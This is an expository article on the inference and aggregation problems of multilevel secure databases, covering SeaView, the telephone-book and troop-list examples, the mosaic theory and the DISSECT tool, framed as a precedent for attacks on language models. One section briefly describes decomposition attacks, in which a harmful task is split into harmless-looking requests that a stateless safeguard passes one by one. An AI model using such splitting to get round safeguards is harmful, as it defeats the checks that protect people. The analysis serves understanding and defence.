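# The inference and aggregation problem in multilevel databases as a precedent for harmful tasks split across language-model requests

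## What were the inference and aggregation problems?

A multilevel database holds items with different security labels and serves users with different clearances. Governments need one when some users of a shared computer system lack clearance for its most sensitive information. During the 1980s and 1990s, researchers in the United States worked out how to build such databases so that no user could read an item above their clearance. They also found that these controls were not enough. A user could work out a forbidden fact from several permitted items, which became known as the inference problem. Some organisations also regarded a collection of items as more sensitive than any item in it, which became known as the aggregation problem.

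### Labels, clearances and the reference monitor

The research assumed a common scheme of labels, which *The SeaView Security Model* (Lunt, Denning and colleagues, 1990) explains plainly. The US Air Force paid for SeaView, a three-year project in which the research institute SRI International and the company Gemini Computers designed a multilevel database.

A label in this scheme has two parts. One is a sensitivity level from an ordered list: UNCLASSIFIED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET, TOP-SECRET. The other is a set of categories, such as CRYPTO, which have no order among themselves. A clearance has the same two parts. If *l* stands for the level and *C* for the set of categories, then label (*l*₁, *C*₁) dominates label (*l*₂, *C*₂) when

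*l*₁ ≥ *l*₂ and *C*₁ ⊇ *C*₂.

A user may read an item only if the user's clearance dominates the item's label. So a person with a TOP-SECRET clearance and no categories cannot read a SECRET item in the CRYPTO category, even though TOP-SECRET outranks SECRET. For most arguments about inference, researchers needed only two levels, which they called HIGH (more restricted) and LOW (less restricted).

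A second rule lets an ordinary program write only at its own level or above. Without it, a program working for a HIGH user could copy HIGH data into a LOW file that any LOW user can open. Together, the two rules are meant to prevent any information flow from HIGH to LOW. They make up what the field calls mandatory security. Under discretionary security, by contrast, a user who can read something can often pass the permission on.

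The reference monitor applies the mandatory rules. Each time a program requests data, the monitor compares the two labels and allows or refuses access. Lunt and colleagues list three requirements: nobody can tamper with the monitor, the system invokes it for every access, and it is small enough for someone to verify that it works correctly. The monitor is the core of the trusted computing base, which is all the code on which security depends.

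In 1985 the US Department of Defense published criteria for grading such systems. Sushil Jajodia summarises the scale in a paper collected in Burns (1993), *Research Directions in Database Security IV*. Grade D is for systems that meet no higher standard. C1 and C2 systems offer discretionary protection, and B1 systems add mandatory labels. Grades from B2 upwards require increasing assurance, particularly against covert channels, which are hidden signalling routes from HIGH to LOW. The top grade, A1, which SeaView's designers were aiming for, requires verified protection.

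### Inference

Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues surveyed the subject in *Inference and Aggregation Issues in Secure Database Management Systems* (1996), written for the National Computer Security Center, a US government body that issued guidance on trusted systems. They define the inference problem as users deducing HIGH information from LOW information they are allowed to see. An inference channel is a route by which someone can make such a deduction.

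The simplest inference channels use arithmetic. Denning, Akl and colleagues (1987), in *Views for Multilevel Database Security*, describe a database of cargo flights. One table gives the weight of each kind of item, and another gives the quantity of each item on each flight. Multiplying the two gives the payload weight. Suppose the payload weight is TOP-SECRET, while the item weight and the quantity are both SECRET. A user with a SECRET clearance who sees 40 crates at 250 kilograms each can work out that they weigh 10,000 kilograms, whether or not the database stores that figure. Denning and colleagues point out that no two of the three quantities can safely carry a lower label than the third.

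Dorothy Denning, then at SRI, had put the general problem in terms of sets in 1986. For a given user, divide the database into the items the user may see (VISIBLE) and the rest (INVISIBLE). Let KNOWN be everything the user knows, whether from earlier queries or from outside the database. There is an inference problem exactly when

KNOWN ∩ INVISIBLE ≠ ∅.

The definition is precise, but nobody can write down the set KNOWN. Denning and many others made the problem manageable by assuming a closed world, in which both the premises and the conclusion of an inference must be in the database. Ashby and colleagues accept that this helps analysis but note that a real adversary will also use specialised knowledge of the field, common knowledge and common sense. Even within the database, a user can learn not only from stored values but also from the name of a column, the absence of a record, or a record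 that disappears because someone has raised its label.

Many inferences are also partial. In an example from Jajodia's paper, the destination of a military aircraft is SECRET, but the amount of fuel each destination requires is not. Ground crew who know how much fuel a plane needs learn something about where it is going. Whether that matters depends on how many destinations need the same amount, and Jajodia supposes there are enough for the threat to be minor.

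Denning and colleagues offer a way to measure such leaks, borrowed from information theory. Let *H*(*x*) be the user's uncertainty about the secret *x*, in bits, and let *H*ᵧ(*x*) be the uncertainty that remains after the user sees *y*. The fraction of the uncertainty that *y* removes is

(*H*(*x*) − *H*ᵧ(*x*)) / *H*(*x*).

This fraction is 0 if *y* reveals nothing about *x* and 1 if it reveals *x* completely. If a plane had eight equally likely destinations and the fuel figure fitted four of them, the uncertainty would fall from 3 bits to 2, and the fraction would be one third. The designer then picks a threshold above which the leak counts as an inference. A threshold of 1 means only exact disclosure counts. The formula does not help with choosing the threshold. Computing the fraction also requires a model of what the user believed beforehand, which is the set KNOWN again.

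### Aggregation and direct disclosure

An aggregation problem exists only where the organisation that owns the data has declared a collection more sensitive than the individual items in it. The database then has to enforce that declaration. These declarations come in two kinds.

In data association, the link between two items is sensitive. The usual example is an organisation whose lists of employees and salaries are not secret, but which wants to hide who earns what. Similarly, the names of companies and government agencies are public, but the fact that a certain company is the contractor for a certain agency is classified. Lunt (1990), in *Research Directions in Database Security, II*, reports an example from a workshop discussion. Nobody would classify the number 17.3 on its own, but it becomes secret when it appears in a table about weapons, in a row labelled "anti-matter" and a column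 labelled "yield". Denning and colleagues give the example of Smith, a cartographer, Jones, a driver, and Davis, an explosives expert. Their names and job titles are only CONFIDENTIAL, but the fact that all three work on a project called Special-Deliveries suggests what the project is for.

In cardinal aggregation, records of the same kind are harmless individually but become sensitive when enough of them are collected.

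Researchers never quite settled the vocabulary. Jajodia's 1991 workshop paper used "aggregation" only for collections and treated data association as a separate problem, with the inference problem covering both. Ashby and colleagues make a distinction that seems more useful, treating inference as a vulnerability that an adversary can exploit and aggregation as a class of rule that defenders write, often to make some inference harder. On this view, a cardinal aggregation rule is an indirect way to protect a secret that may not appear in the rule.

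Both problems differ from direct disclosure, in which a user receives HIGH information without having to deduce it. For example, a person with a HIGH clearance can log in at LOW by mistake and type in HIGH data, which is then labeled LOW and can be read by anyone at LOW. According to Ashby and colleagues, data association rules guard against direct disclosure, because the link between two pieces of data is itself classified, and a table that lists names beside salaries shows that link. Cardinal aggregation rules mostly guard against inference, because even the whole collection doesn't state the secret explicitly, and a reader has to deduce it.

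### The telephone book, the troop list and the circuit outages

The standard example of cardinal aggregation is the telephone book of an intelligence agency. Each entry is unclassified, but the complete book is classified. Ashby and colleagues identify several things the agency might be trying to hide: the number of people in each unit, and therefore what the unit can do; the size of the agency as a whole; the identities of special employees; and the presence of special skills. Each takes a different number of entries to reveal. Estimating the size of the agency takes a large part of the book, while counting the staff of one small unit might take a single page. If the secret is the identity of one employee, a single entry could be enough, and limiting the number of entries per reader would not protect it. The rule as stated doesn't specify which of these secrets the agency meant to protect,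 and Ashby and colleagues conclude that it must clearly understand what needs protection before it sets a rule.

The second example is the US Army's troop list, a list of the Army's organisations. Information about each organisation is unclassified, even where its mission is classified, but the list as a whole is classified. The secret is easier to guess than in the first example, and is probably the Army's capacity to fight a war. An adversary who collected the entries for combat units, and knew from open sources what each type of unit can do, would have that secret without looking at the support organisations or the ones with civilian staff. So although the rule is about the size of the collection, which units it contains seems to matter more than how many. There may be other routes to the secret. Ashby and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether someone could collect only the communications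 units, work out the Army's tactical communications capability, and infer its fighting strength from that. To write a complete rule, someone would have to answer that question for every type of unit with any known relation to combat.

The third example comes from network management. A report that one circuit is out of service is not sensitive, but the full list of current outages is. Ashby and colleagues suppose that the rule protects knowledge of where the network is weak. An adversary who knows of one or two outages cannot mount an effective attack, but one who knows of them all may see that the network temporarily has a single point of failure. The rule fits its purpose better here than in the other two cases, because the danger grows with the share of the list that the adversary holds. The secret is also short-lived, because repairs change which circuits are out.

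In each case the organisation could have avoided the problem by classifying every item, but it chose not to because people need the items to do their work. The Army cannot operate efficiently if the existence of each unit is secret, and classifying every circuit fault is impractical. Ashby and colleagues trace most cardinal aggregation rules to this kind of conflict between protecting information and dealing efficiently with outside organisations, much of whose business is unclassified. The rules are a compromise, and they do not settle how many items are too many.

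### Leaks without a broken mechanism

A LOW user can copy out the telephone book one entry at a time without forging a label or bypassing a check. For each request, the reference monitor compares the user's LOW clearance with the entry's LOW label and correctly grants access. The user forms the sensitive conclusion outside the computer, in their notes or head, where the monitor has no control. A proof that the monitor is correct would establish only that it makes each comparison properly.

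Better engineering of the trusted components did not help, because the leak depends on the values in the database, what they mean and the labels people have attached to them, none of which is part of the product that the evaluators grade. Ashby and colleagues write that an A1 system is "just as effective (or ineffective)" as a B1 system against these weaknesses. The 1985 criteria contain no requirement that directly addresses inference or aggregation. Ashby and colleagues think this is right, and assign the problem to the people who build, buy and accredit each system, since only they know what its data means.

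A correctly designed database does prevent one sort of inference. Jajodia describes an unclassified table of employees and their projects and a SECRET table of projects and their types. An unclassified user asks for the names of all employees whose projects appear in both tables. The answer contains only unclassified names, yet it reveals which employees work on projects listed in the SECRET table. The remedy is to compute every answer only from data the user could already read, which Denning and colleagues make an axiom of their design. This works because the system can exclude the HIGH data from the computation, so it does not prevent inferences drawn from LOW data alone.

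Covert channels are a useful contrast, partly because people confused them with the inference problem. Lunt and colleagues illustrate a covert channel with a lock on a piece of data. Suppose malicious software is running with a HIGH clearance. It can't write to a LOW file, but it can lock and unlock data whose lock status a LOW program can observe. Locked stands for 1 and unlocked for 0, so the HIGH program can send a secret bit by bit. Such a channel needs HIGH data to be present, a HIGH program that deliberately sends it, a LOW program that receives it, and a code that the two programs share.

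Inference requires only the person at LOW, because other users have already entered the premises, openly and for ordinary reasons. The deduction also works even if the HIGH fact was never in the database, as with the payload weight, whereas a covert channel can transmit only data that the system holds. Engineers can look for a covert channel in the product's design and try to close it, and this work counts towards the grades from B2 upwards. An agency that paid for a higher grade therefore got protection against covert channels but no additional protection against inference.

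### Origins of the research

The textbook *Security in Computing* traces the inference problem back at least to 1970, and much of the early work concerned statistical databases, which publish totals and averages about people. The version with labels and clearances took shape in 1982 at a summer study on multilevel database security in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, sponsored by the Air Force Studies Board of the National Academy of Sciences. Denning, who was helping to organise the study, proposed basing security on views. A view is a stored definition of some part of the data, and it can include figures calculated from other figures. Because a view can describe almost any set of facts, Denning saw it as a way to label combinations of items as well as single items. Denning and colleagues later wrote that a study group she led with Peter Neumann decided that the idea deserved further research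 but left many problems open.

Most of the concepts date from the second half of the 1980s. Denning wrote her preliminary note on the inference problem for a government workshop in June 1986, and in August she and Matthew Morgenstern, also at SRI, completed a study of military database technology. The 1987 paper by Denning and colleagues distinguished associations between different things from associations that depend on quantity. Thomas Hinke of the contractor TRW published a paper on detecting inference and aggregation in 1988, and Ashby and colleagues credit him with the term "cardinal aggregation". Teresa Lunt of SRI published a paper on the facts and fallacies of inference and aggregation in 1989.

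Lunt also organised a series of small workshops that the Air Force paid for through its Rome Air Development Center. The first took place in Menlo Park, California, in May 1988, and others followed in New Hampshire, New York State and Rhode Island over the next three years. The centre, by then renamed Rome Laboratory, sponsored the sixth in Maine in June 1994. About twenty people attended the 1989 meeting, including researchers, military sponsors and engineers from database companies such as Oracle. A month before the meeting, Gary Smith of George Mason University sent them a "homework problem", a sample application with security requirements for each team to implement on its own system. According to Lunt's summary, they learned from the exercise that they could not tell how to protect a data item until they knew what made it classified.

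By the 1991 workshop, the 1982 agenda was nearly complete. Joe Giordano, who managed the programme for the Air Force, told the participants that the SeaView prototype would finish it and that the coming decade needed a new agenda. Inference was still on the list of unsolved problems, and the workshop opened with a session on it.

### Decomposition attacks and stateless safeguards

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to requests in ordinary language, and its developers usually add safeguards meant to refuse harmful requests. In a decomposition attack, a person splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and then combines the answers. A stateless safeguard, which evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones, has much the same problem as the reference monitor with the telephone book. It can evaluate every request correctly on its own while the person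 assembles something it would have refused to provide all at once.

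## Who could say which combinations of facts were sensitive?

Before a database could withhold a sensitive combination of facts, someone had to write down which combinations were sensitive. The US military normally put these rules in a classification guide, which Defense Department regulations required. Victoria Ashby of MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, read many of these guides and described them at the 1991 workshop in Rhode Island. According to the workshop summary in Burns, she found that they lacked the detail a database designer needed to label individual records or the values in them.

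Someone who handles paper documents can use judgement to fill such gaps one document at a time, but a database designer has to fill them in advance, including for records that nobody has entered yet.

### What the guides left out

Ashby also found guides whose rules created inference problems. In one example, individual movements of cargo were unclassified, but the plan that determined them was classified. Anyone who sees enough of the movements can infer the plan. How many would be enough is hard to say, because a few shipments to an unexpected port could reveal more than hundreds on a routine route.

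In some Army systems, a set of up to five records was unclassified, but a larger set was SECRET, as was any sum or average calculated over more than five records.

A program can apply this rule, but the results can be odd. If ten units are split into two groups of five, the total fuel held by each group is unclassified. A user can add the two totals to get the total for all ten units, which the rule makes SECRET. The rule also treats an average over six records the same as the six records themselves, although the average reveals much less. Statistical offices, by contrast, publish totals and averages to hide the individual records.

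The workshop summary gives no reason for choosing five. Much of the discussion was about enforcement, such as limiting the totals that LOW users could compute or raising an alarm when a LOW user asked for too many records.

Ashby and colleagues later described the order in which they thought this work should happen. An organisation first decides what information it must protect, then writes rules for classifying it and for which users may see what. A designer lays out tables and attaches labels only after that. They complained that people often state inference and aggregation problems as labels on tables, without describing the information that the labels should protect. The five-record rule seems to be an example.

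Lunt had recorded a smaller version of the same problem in 1989. Suppose employees' names are unclassified and their skills are SECRET. The organisation may want to hide that it employs people with certain skills at all, in which case the designer must hide the list of skills. Or it may only want to hide which employee has which skill, in which case the designer can leave the list open and hide the link to the names. Gary Smith, who had set the workshop's homework problem, pointed out that most systems then being designed did not distinguish between the two cases.

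Automation would not have supplied the missing policy. At the 1991 workshop, LouAnna Notargiacomo, also of MITRE, discussed software that would label data by applying a list of classification rules. Lunt noted that someone would have to check the list against real-world policy, which is also hard. If the guides were as thin as Ashby found them, there was often little policy to check it against.

### The staff of a fictional company

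Ashby and colleagues work through an invented case in which it is clear from the start what must be kept secret. The Acme Technology Company carries out projects for government agencies and commercial clients, and some of its research projects use "critical technologies". The classification levels are UNCLASSIFIED, LOW and HIGH. A user with a LOW clearance may know that Acme works with critical technologies, but only a user with a HIGH clearance may know which ones.

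Acme also records each employee's education, including the degree and main subject. Each record is UNCLASSIFIED, but together they could show what the company is good at, and so which technologies it is working on. Acme therefore adds a cardinal aggregation rule under which the degrees and subjects of all employees together are more sensitive than those of any one employee.

The rule covers the complete collection, so a sensible adversary would stop short of that. Ashby and colleagues suggest several possible limits on a partial collection: everyone on a particular project, ten employees, ten per cent of employees, or (presumably as a joke) all employees with blue eyes. They do not choose between these, but conclude that someone has to state explicit criteria before anyone can enforce the rule.

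A simple limit on the number of records a user could read would probably allow some sensitive combinations and block harmless ones. Suppose that Acme has 2,000 employees, and eight of them have doctorates in the physics of one unusual kind of sensor. Those eight records might reveal the technology, but a limit of ten per cent would let a user read 200. A user who read the records of 300 accountants and clerks would exceed the limit and learn nothing about any technology. Setting the limit by project seems better, because the degrees of a whole team are a fairly good guide to its work, but the records of three or four specialists could be enough for an adversary.

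The example is also inconsistent, though this may be only a slip. Ashby and colleagues label the collection HIGH in their main discussion but LOW in their table of rules and their database design. If the collection is LOW, a user with a LOW clearance may read every degree and subject in the company and work out which technologies it uses, which is HIGH information. The rule would then protect the secret only from users with no clearance. It was apparently easy to write a rule that did not fit the secret, even though the company was fictional and they had chosen the secret themselves.

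The designer can implement Acme's other rules with ordinary labels. For example, the designer can hide which client sponsors which project by putting the links in a separate table labeled HIGH. For the education records, Ashby and colleagues label every record UNCLASSIFIED and rely on an unspecified mechanism to control access to multiple records. They warn that this adds a vulnerability, because users without a clearance may be able to assemble the collection in ways that nobody intended or can detect. Arguably, users could already assemble the collection before the rule prohibited it.

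### Is the collection itself the secret?

Some researchers blamed the policies rather than the lack of mechanisms. Catherine Meadows of the Naval Research Laboratory wrote a position paper on aggregation for the third Air Force workshop, in 1990. Ashby and colleagues cite her view that cardinal aggregation policies are fundamentally unsound. They add that nobody should be surprised if effective mechanisms for an unsound policy are hard to find.

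They do not give her reasons, but the examples above suggest some. Under the Army's rule, a user could calculate a SECRET total from two unclassified ones. At Acme, a count would stop a user who read about accountants but might miss one who read about physicists. More generally, any user can write down the permitted items and assemble the forbidden collection from them.

Researchers had already reached a similar verdict on rules that set an item's label by its value. Lunt gives the example of a table in which salaries above $75,000 are SECRET and lower ones are unclassified. If everyone gets a ten per cent rise, an employee on $70,000 now earns $77,000. If the record then disappears from the unclassified table, LOW users can notice and work out why. If it stays, the database violates the rule. The participants in the 1989 workshop seem to have generally agreed that such rules were an unsound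 basis for mandatory security.

Others thought organisations had named the wrong thing as the secret. In the discussion of the Army's rule in 1991, some participants argued that the information to protect was whatever someone could infer from the set of records, rather than the set itself. Jajodia's paper in Burns makes a similar point about names and salaries, where the secret is the link between the two lists rather than the lists themselves.

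According to Ashby and colleagues, Lunt took this approach to data association in a 1989 paper on the facts and fallacies of the subject. The sensitive relationship is definite, so a designer can store it separately and give it its own label. The approach does not carry over directly to the telephone book or the Army's records, because a collection of similar records has no such relationship to remove. Motro, Marks and Jajodia nevertheless argued in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (1994) that it should be possible to state the specific secrets in a database and limit how fully they are disclosed.

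These positions are partly compatible, since someone who thinks the real secret is what the records reveal can agree with Meadows that a limit of five records is a poor policy.

 

Naming the secret lets a designer ask how much each record contributes to it and leave the accountants out of the rule. It also lets a reviewer test whether the rule works, which is impossible if nobody has written down what the rule is for.

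It also has drawbacks. An owner may have several secrets in mind, as with the telephone book, and each needs a different rule. A named secret is harder to enforce than a number, because what people can infer depends on what they already know. A written list of secrets can also be sensitive. Participants at the 1991 workshop discussed the example of a rule that all flights to Baghdad are top secret. A LOW user who saw that rule, or worked it out from which entries the database rejected, would learn something. For this reason, SeaView's designers put labels on the rules themselves.

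The main argument for cardinal aggregation rules was that people need access to single items to do their work. This is true even when an organisation can name the secret it is protecting. Acme may know that it is protecting its technologies, but its personnel office still needs to look up employees' degrees.

Labelling everything HIGH and giving every user a HIGH clearance would end the inference problem. But Ashby and colleagues point out that people would then hold clearances they should not have, and staff might have to review and downgrade much of what the organisation produces. Rules about quantity avoided these problems, but that does not show that they protected anything.

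Ashby and colleagues leave the choice to the owner of the data. They offer no method for identifying sensitive collections, because an owner can define one in almost any arbitrary way to protect almost any fact. Within one organisation's database, that freedom mostly affects its own staff, but it matters more widely when a government owns the data and the public is asking for it.

### Classification by compilation

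The US government's general secrecy rules were closer to the view that the secret should be named. President Obama signed Executive Order 13526 in December 2009, and it was still in force in early 2025. Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. President Clinton's 1995 order had nearly the same wording.

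Under this test, size alone does not justify classification. If Acme were a government laboratory, an official could classify the full list of degrees by pointing to the technologies it reveals, provided those technologies qualified for classification. An official who wanted to keep the Army's five-record rule would have to identify what the sixth record adds.

Under this test, an official still has to judge when a partial list reveals the association, and two officials could reasonably disagree. The order also covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not stop a private person from compiling the same facts from public sources.

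### The mosaic theory

The government has used a related argument in court, called the "mosaic theory", to withhold single items. The theory holds that a fact that looks harmless may let an adversary complete a picture. Ashby and colleagues describe a similar concern in operations security, the practice of stopping outsiders from inferring secrets from unclassified signs.

In 1972, a federal appeals court ruled on a book by Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer. The judges reasoned that an item may seem trivial to an uninformed reader but important to someone with a broad view of the subject. They also thought that courts were poorly equipped to second-guess decisions about which items were sensitive. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), another appeals court compared intelligence work to building a mosaic.

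Many later disputes arose under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. In 2003 an appeals court allowed the Justice Department to withhold the names of people detained after the attacks of September 2001. The court accepted that a full list could help terrorist groups build a picture of the investigation.

Under a cardinal aggregation rule, the agency with the telephone book would release any single entry. An agency that relies on the mosaic theory can refuse to release even one, because someone might already have the others. This avoids the problem of counting but gives up the openness that cardinal aggregation rules were supposed to preserve.

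David Pozen criticised this use of the theory in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepted that the theory is essentially valid, since adversaries do combine scattered facts. But he objected that agencies had applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable, conflicted with the Act's text and purpose, and invited abuse. He wanted judges to examine agencies' claims under the theory more closely.

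Falsifying a mosaic claim raises much the same problem that Dorothy Denning met with the set KNOWN. To reject the claim, a judge would need some idea of what the adversary already knows, which neither the judge nor the agency can list. The agency can at least explain what picture it fears and how the requested item would help complete it, since without that explanation almost any fact could qualify as part of a mosaic.

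### "Sensitive but unclassified" information, 1984–1987

The US government also tried to extend this reasoning to unclassified information. In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of telecommunications and computer systems. Part of its justification was that unclassified information can reveal classified information when someone combines enough of it. The directive gave the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that specialises in communications and codes, a leading role in protecting government computers, including some that held no classified data.

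In October 1986 John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, issued a policy on "sensitive but unclassified" information under the directive. It covered information whose disclosure could harm national security or other federal interests, and those interests were defined broadly enough to include economic, industrial and agricultural information. The policy had neither a threshold like the Army's nor a named secret like Acme's, so an official could apply it to a very large share of what the government knew.

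Around the same time, defence and intelligence officials approached companies that sold access to databases of published material. One was Mead Data Central, which ran the Lexis and Nexis services for searching court decisions and news articles. The officials were concerned about foreign users and raised the possibility of restricting access.

The individual articles were already public, so the concern was how easily customers could find and combine them, which was the service they were paying for. Ashby and colleagues note that every database is in some sense an aggregation, and that information becomes more valuable when someone gathers it and makes it easy to reach. Objecting to aggregation itself therefore meant objecting to the companies' whole business.

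Librarians, database companies and members of Congress protested. In March 1987 Frank Carlucci, who had replaced Poindexter, withdrew the October policy. Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988. The Act made the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, responsible for security standards for federal computers that held sensitive but unclassified information, with technical advice from the NSA. Congress also specified that the Act gave agencies no authority to restrict privately owned or public-domain information.

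The Act still required agencies to protect some unclassified information. Ashby and colleagues give personnel, financial, contracting and investigation records as examples. An official can usually recognise such a record by looking at it, without knowing what else the reader has seen.

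## Could designers find the dangerous combinations in advance?

A designer who knows which facts are HIGH still has to find out whether someone could infer them from the LOW facts. Checking by hand works only for very small databases, because even forty items have more than a trillion possible combinations. From the mid-1980s, researchers looked for definitions of the problem that a program could check before anyone used the database.

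### Facts that follow from other facts

Under Dorothy Denning's 1986 definition, there is an inference problem when the sets KNOWN and INVISIBLE overlap. The definition leaves open how a fact gets into KNOWN. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had described that step in 1984, in an account that Ashby and colleagues summarise. Write *x* → *y* if someone can infer *y* from *x*. Every fact lets you infer itself, and inferences can be chained, so if *x* → *y* and *y* → *z*, then *x* → *z*. A set of facts *S* is inferentially closed if it already contains everything that follows from it:

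if *x* ∈ *S* and *x* → *y*, then *y* ∈ *S*.

Let *E*(*L*) be the set of all answers that a user at level *L* may see. There is an inference problem if *E*(*L*) is not closed. In the earlier cargo flight example, the set is not closed because the payload weight has a higher label but follows from two facts that the user may see.

This definition can be too strict if taken literally. Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and two colleagues at SRI give an example in IFIP (1992), the proceedings of a Vancouver conference on database security. If a company president's salary of $2,000,000 is SECRET, then under the usual rule for derived data, the fact that it exceeds $50,000 is also SECRET, even though anyone could have guessed it. The SRI group therefore counted a leak only when LOW data implied a fact that someone had explicitly protected.

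Goguen and Meseguer did not specify what the arrow stands for, which could be formal logic, statistics or expert knowledge. They warned that for most interesting kinds of inference, the question of whether a fact follows from a set of facts is at best semidecidable, meaning that some algorithm will always confirm that a fact follows if it does, but may run forever if it doesn't. While the program is still running, a designer can't tell whether the secret is safe or the proof is just long.

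How hard it is to find inference channels in advance depends on the logic used to model the database. Garvey, Lunt and Mark Stickel discuss two cases in Burns. Propositional logic combines simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", and a program can always determine whether one statement follows from others, though this may take a great deal of computation. First-order logic adds rules about everything of a certain kind, such as "every flight that carries munitions has an escort". With first-order logic, they write, nobody can know whether a channel exists until someone finds one. They thought propositional logic was enough to model most databases.

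In 1990 Bhavani Thuraisingham of MITRE proved that the general inference problem is unsolvable, meaning that no algorithm can take any multilevel database with any set of inference rules and always finish with a correct answer to whether users at a given level can infer something above it. A result like this should hold because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it follows from given premises. If we label the premises LOW and the statement HIGH, a perfect checker for inference channels would decide whether the statement follows from the premises, so no such checker can exist.

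Such a result assumes that a single procedure must handle every case and that the rules can be as expressive as first-order logic. It does not rule out checking a particular database against a short list of simple rules. It also does not depend on users having outside knowledge, because the problem is unsolvable even if someone has written down every rule they might apply.

Since the general problem was unsolvable, Leonard Binns of the US Department of Defense proposed in another IFIP paper to define one class of inference at a time, solve each class separately and then combine the solutions.

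### Measuring a leak in bits

Goguen and Meseguer's arrow either holds or doesn't, so it can't represent a partial leak. The information measure described earlier, which Denning and Matthew Morgenstern called INFER, expresses partial leaks as the fraction of the user's uncertainty that a fact removes.

Suppose a secret site is at one of eight equally likely places, so the user's uncertainty is 3 bits. Three unclassified facts describe the site: whether it is on the coast, whether it is north of a certain river, and whether it has a railway. Each of the eight possible combinations of answers fits exactly one place, so the facts are independent and each is true of half the places.

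| Facts the user has seen | Places left | Uncertainty left | INFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 bits | 0 |
| Any one | 4 | 2 bits | 1/3 |
| Any two | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| All three | 1 | 0 bits | 1 |

If the designer sets the threshold at one half and tests the facts one at a time, all three pass, even though together they reveal the site.

A lower threshold would help in this case but not in general. Suppose two couriers each toss a coin to choose between two cities, and the secret is whether they are in the same city. Knowing one courier's destination doesn't help to answer this, so each destination scores 0, but the pair scores 1. No threshold for single facts could catch this, so a designer who relies on the measure has to compute it for combinations of facts, and there are far too many to check.

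Ashby and colleagues report that Denning and Morgenstern themselves pointed out two drawbacks. One is that it is difficult or impossible to determine how much uncertainty remains after the user has seen a fact.

The measure also ignores how hard the deduction is. Anyone who holds an encrypted message can in principle try every key until readable text appears. For most ciphers the encrypted text therefore scores 1, the same as the plain text, although trying every key may be hopeless in practice. *Lower Level Inference Control in Statistical Database Systems* (Lipton and Wong, 1984) exempts any inference for which the work grows exponentially. That seems reasonable for encryption, but the designer then has to estimate the adversary's computing power as well as their knowledge.

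Morgenstern then defined a "sphere of influence" as everything a user could infer, with more than a chosen degree of certainty, from a core of data. A program could work forwards from the core, or backwards from a secret to the LOW data that bears on it. The SRI group found this theoretically appealing but wrote that it had proved impractical for realistic problems. They made a similar complaint about a Ford Aerospace design that used a network of probabilities, because it needed many figures that were hard to estimate.

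### Second paths

Other researchers gave up on measuring inference and looked for a pattern in the design of the tables. Binns, in IFIP, gives the example of a small payroll database whose designer wants to hide what each employee earns and has classified the link between employees and their grades.

| Table | What it links | Label |
|---|---|---|
| EMP-GRADE | Employee and grade | CONFIDENTIAL |
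| GRADE-SALARY | Grade and salary | UNCLASSIFIED |
| EMP-JOB | Employee and job | UNCLASSIFIED |
| JOB-GRADE | Job and minimum grade | UNCLASSIFIED |

An unclassified user can't find Smith's salary by looking up Smith's grade. But the user can see that Smith is a senior technical analyst, that the job requires at least grade 13, and that grade 13 pays about $45,000. Together, these facts give Smith's minimum salary, which may be close enough to the actual figure.

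A program can find this without understanding anything about pay. It treats the columns as points and the tables as links between them, and lists every path between two columns that doesn't visit the same table or column twice. The level of a path is the highest label on any table along it. The program flags two columns if there are paths *p*₁ and *p*₂ between them such that

level(*p*₁) ≠ level(*p*₂).

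Here the path through EMP-GRADE is CONFIDENTIAL and the path through EMP-JOB is UNCLASSIFIED, so the program flags employee and salary.

Thomas Hinke had proposed this kind of search at TRW in 1988. Its main attraction was that the program could find the route from job to pay using the tables alone, so nobody had to write a rule saying that pay depends on the job. But two paths between the same columns may not mean the same thing. A table of offices might link an employee to the city where they work, while a table of projects links the same employee to the client's city. A search that uses only links and labels will flag the pair even if knowing one city doesn't help anyone infer the other.

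Binns and another researcher, T. Y. Lin, disagreed about whether the payroll database had a problem. Under Lin's definition it did not, because employees and salaries were each unclassified and nobody had declared the pair sensitive. Binns assumed that whoever classified the grades had done so to protect the salaries. Lin's approach required people to list the sensitive pairs themselves, and classification guides often left them out. Binns's approach spared people that work, but a program had to infer their intentions, so he let the designer override its results.

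Binns suggested two ways to reduce the many flags a large database could produce. One was to estimate how reliably each link identifies the next item, multiply the estimates along the path, and ignore any path whose result is below a threshold. A path of four links that each work 80 per cent of the time would score about 41 per cent. The other was to ignore long paths, on the grounds that people are unlikely to notice them. This avoids estimating probabilities, but an adversary who could run the same search could find the long paths too.

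### DISSECT and AERIE

SRI built a tool called DISSECT (Database Inference System Security Tool), which read the design of a multilevel database and drew it as a graph. In an example from IFIP, one unclassified table lists each flight's number, departure time and destination. Another gives the type of mission for each flight number, and a third gives the cargo. The link between a flight's mission and its departure time and destination is secret. DISSECT would highlight the path that connects them through the flight number, and the designer could close it by classifying the mission table as SECRET.

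The design then looks safe, but someone who knows the cargo may be able to guess the mission, even though no table records that connection. The SRI group therefore planned for DISSECT to prompt the designer for such connections and add them to the graph. Once the designer enters the fact that cargo sometimes predicts mission, DISSECT can also detect the path through the cargo table.

The group distinguished three kinds of inference channel. A deductive channel is a complete proof of a HIGH fact from stored LOW facts. An abductive channel is a proof that works only if the user assumes something, for example that a particular cargo means a particular mission. A probabilistic channel makes a HIGH fact likely without proving it. The group expected deductive channels to be fairly rare and easy to find, and the other two kinds to be more common and harder to find.

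The finished prototype mostly handled the easy kind. According to Ashby and colleagues, it detected chains of tables that share identifying columns, and columns that a user could match because the designer had declared that their types overlapped. The designer still had to judge whether two paths expressed the same relationship. DISSECT could then raise labels automatically, using penalties the designer assigned to each change.

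DISSECT examined the design of the tables rather than the records in them, so it missed leaks that depend on the records. If there are only a few flights, a user may be able to guess which mission each one belongs to. If both tables are in the same order, the user can match them row by row. A new flight also adds a row to each table at about the same time, so anyone watching both tables can link the flight to its mission. The SRI group expected to remove many of the most serious channels, but not to find every one.

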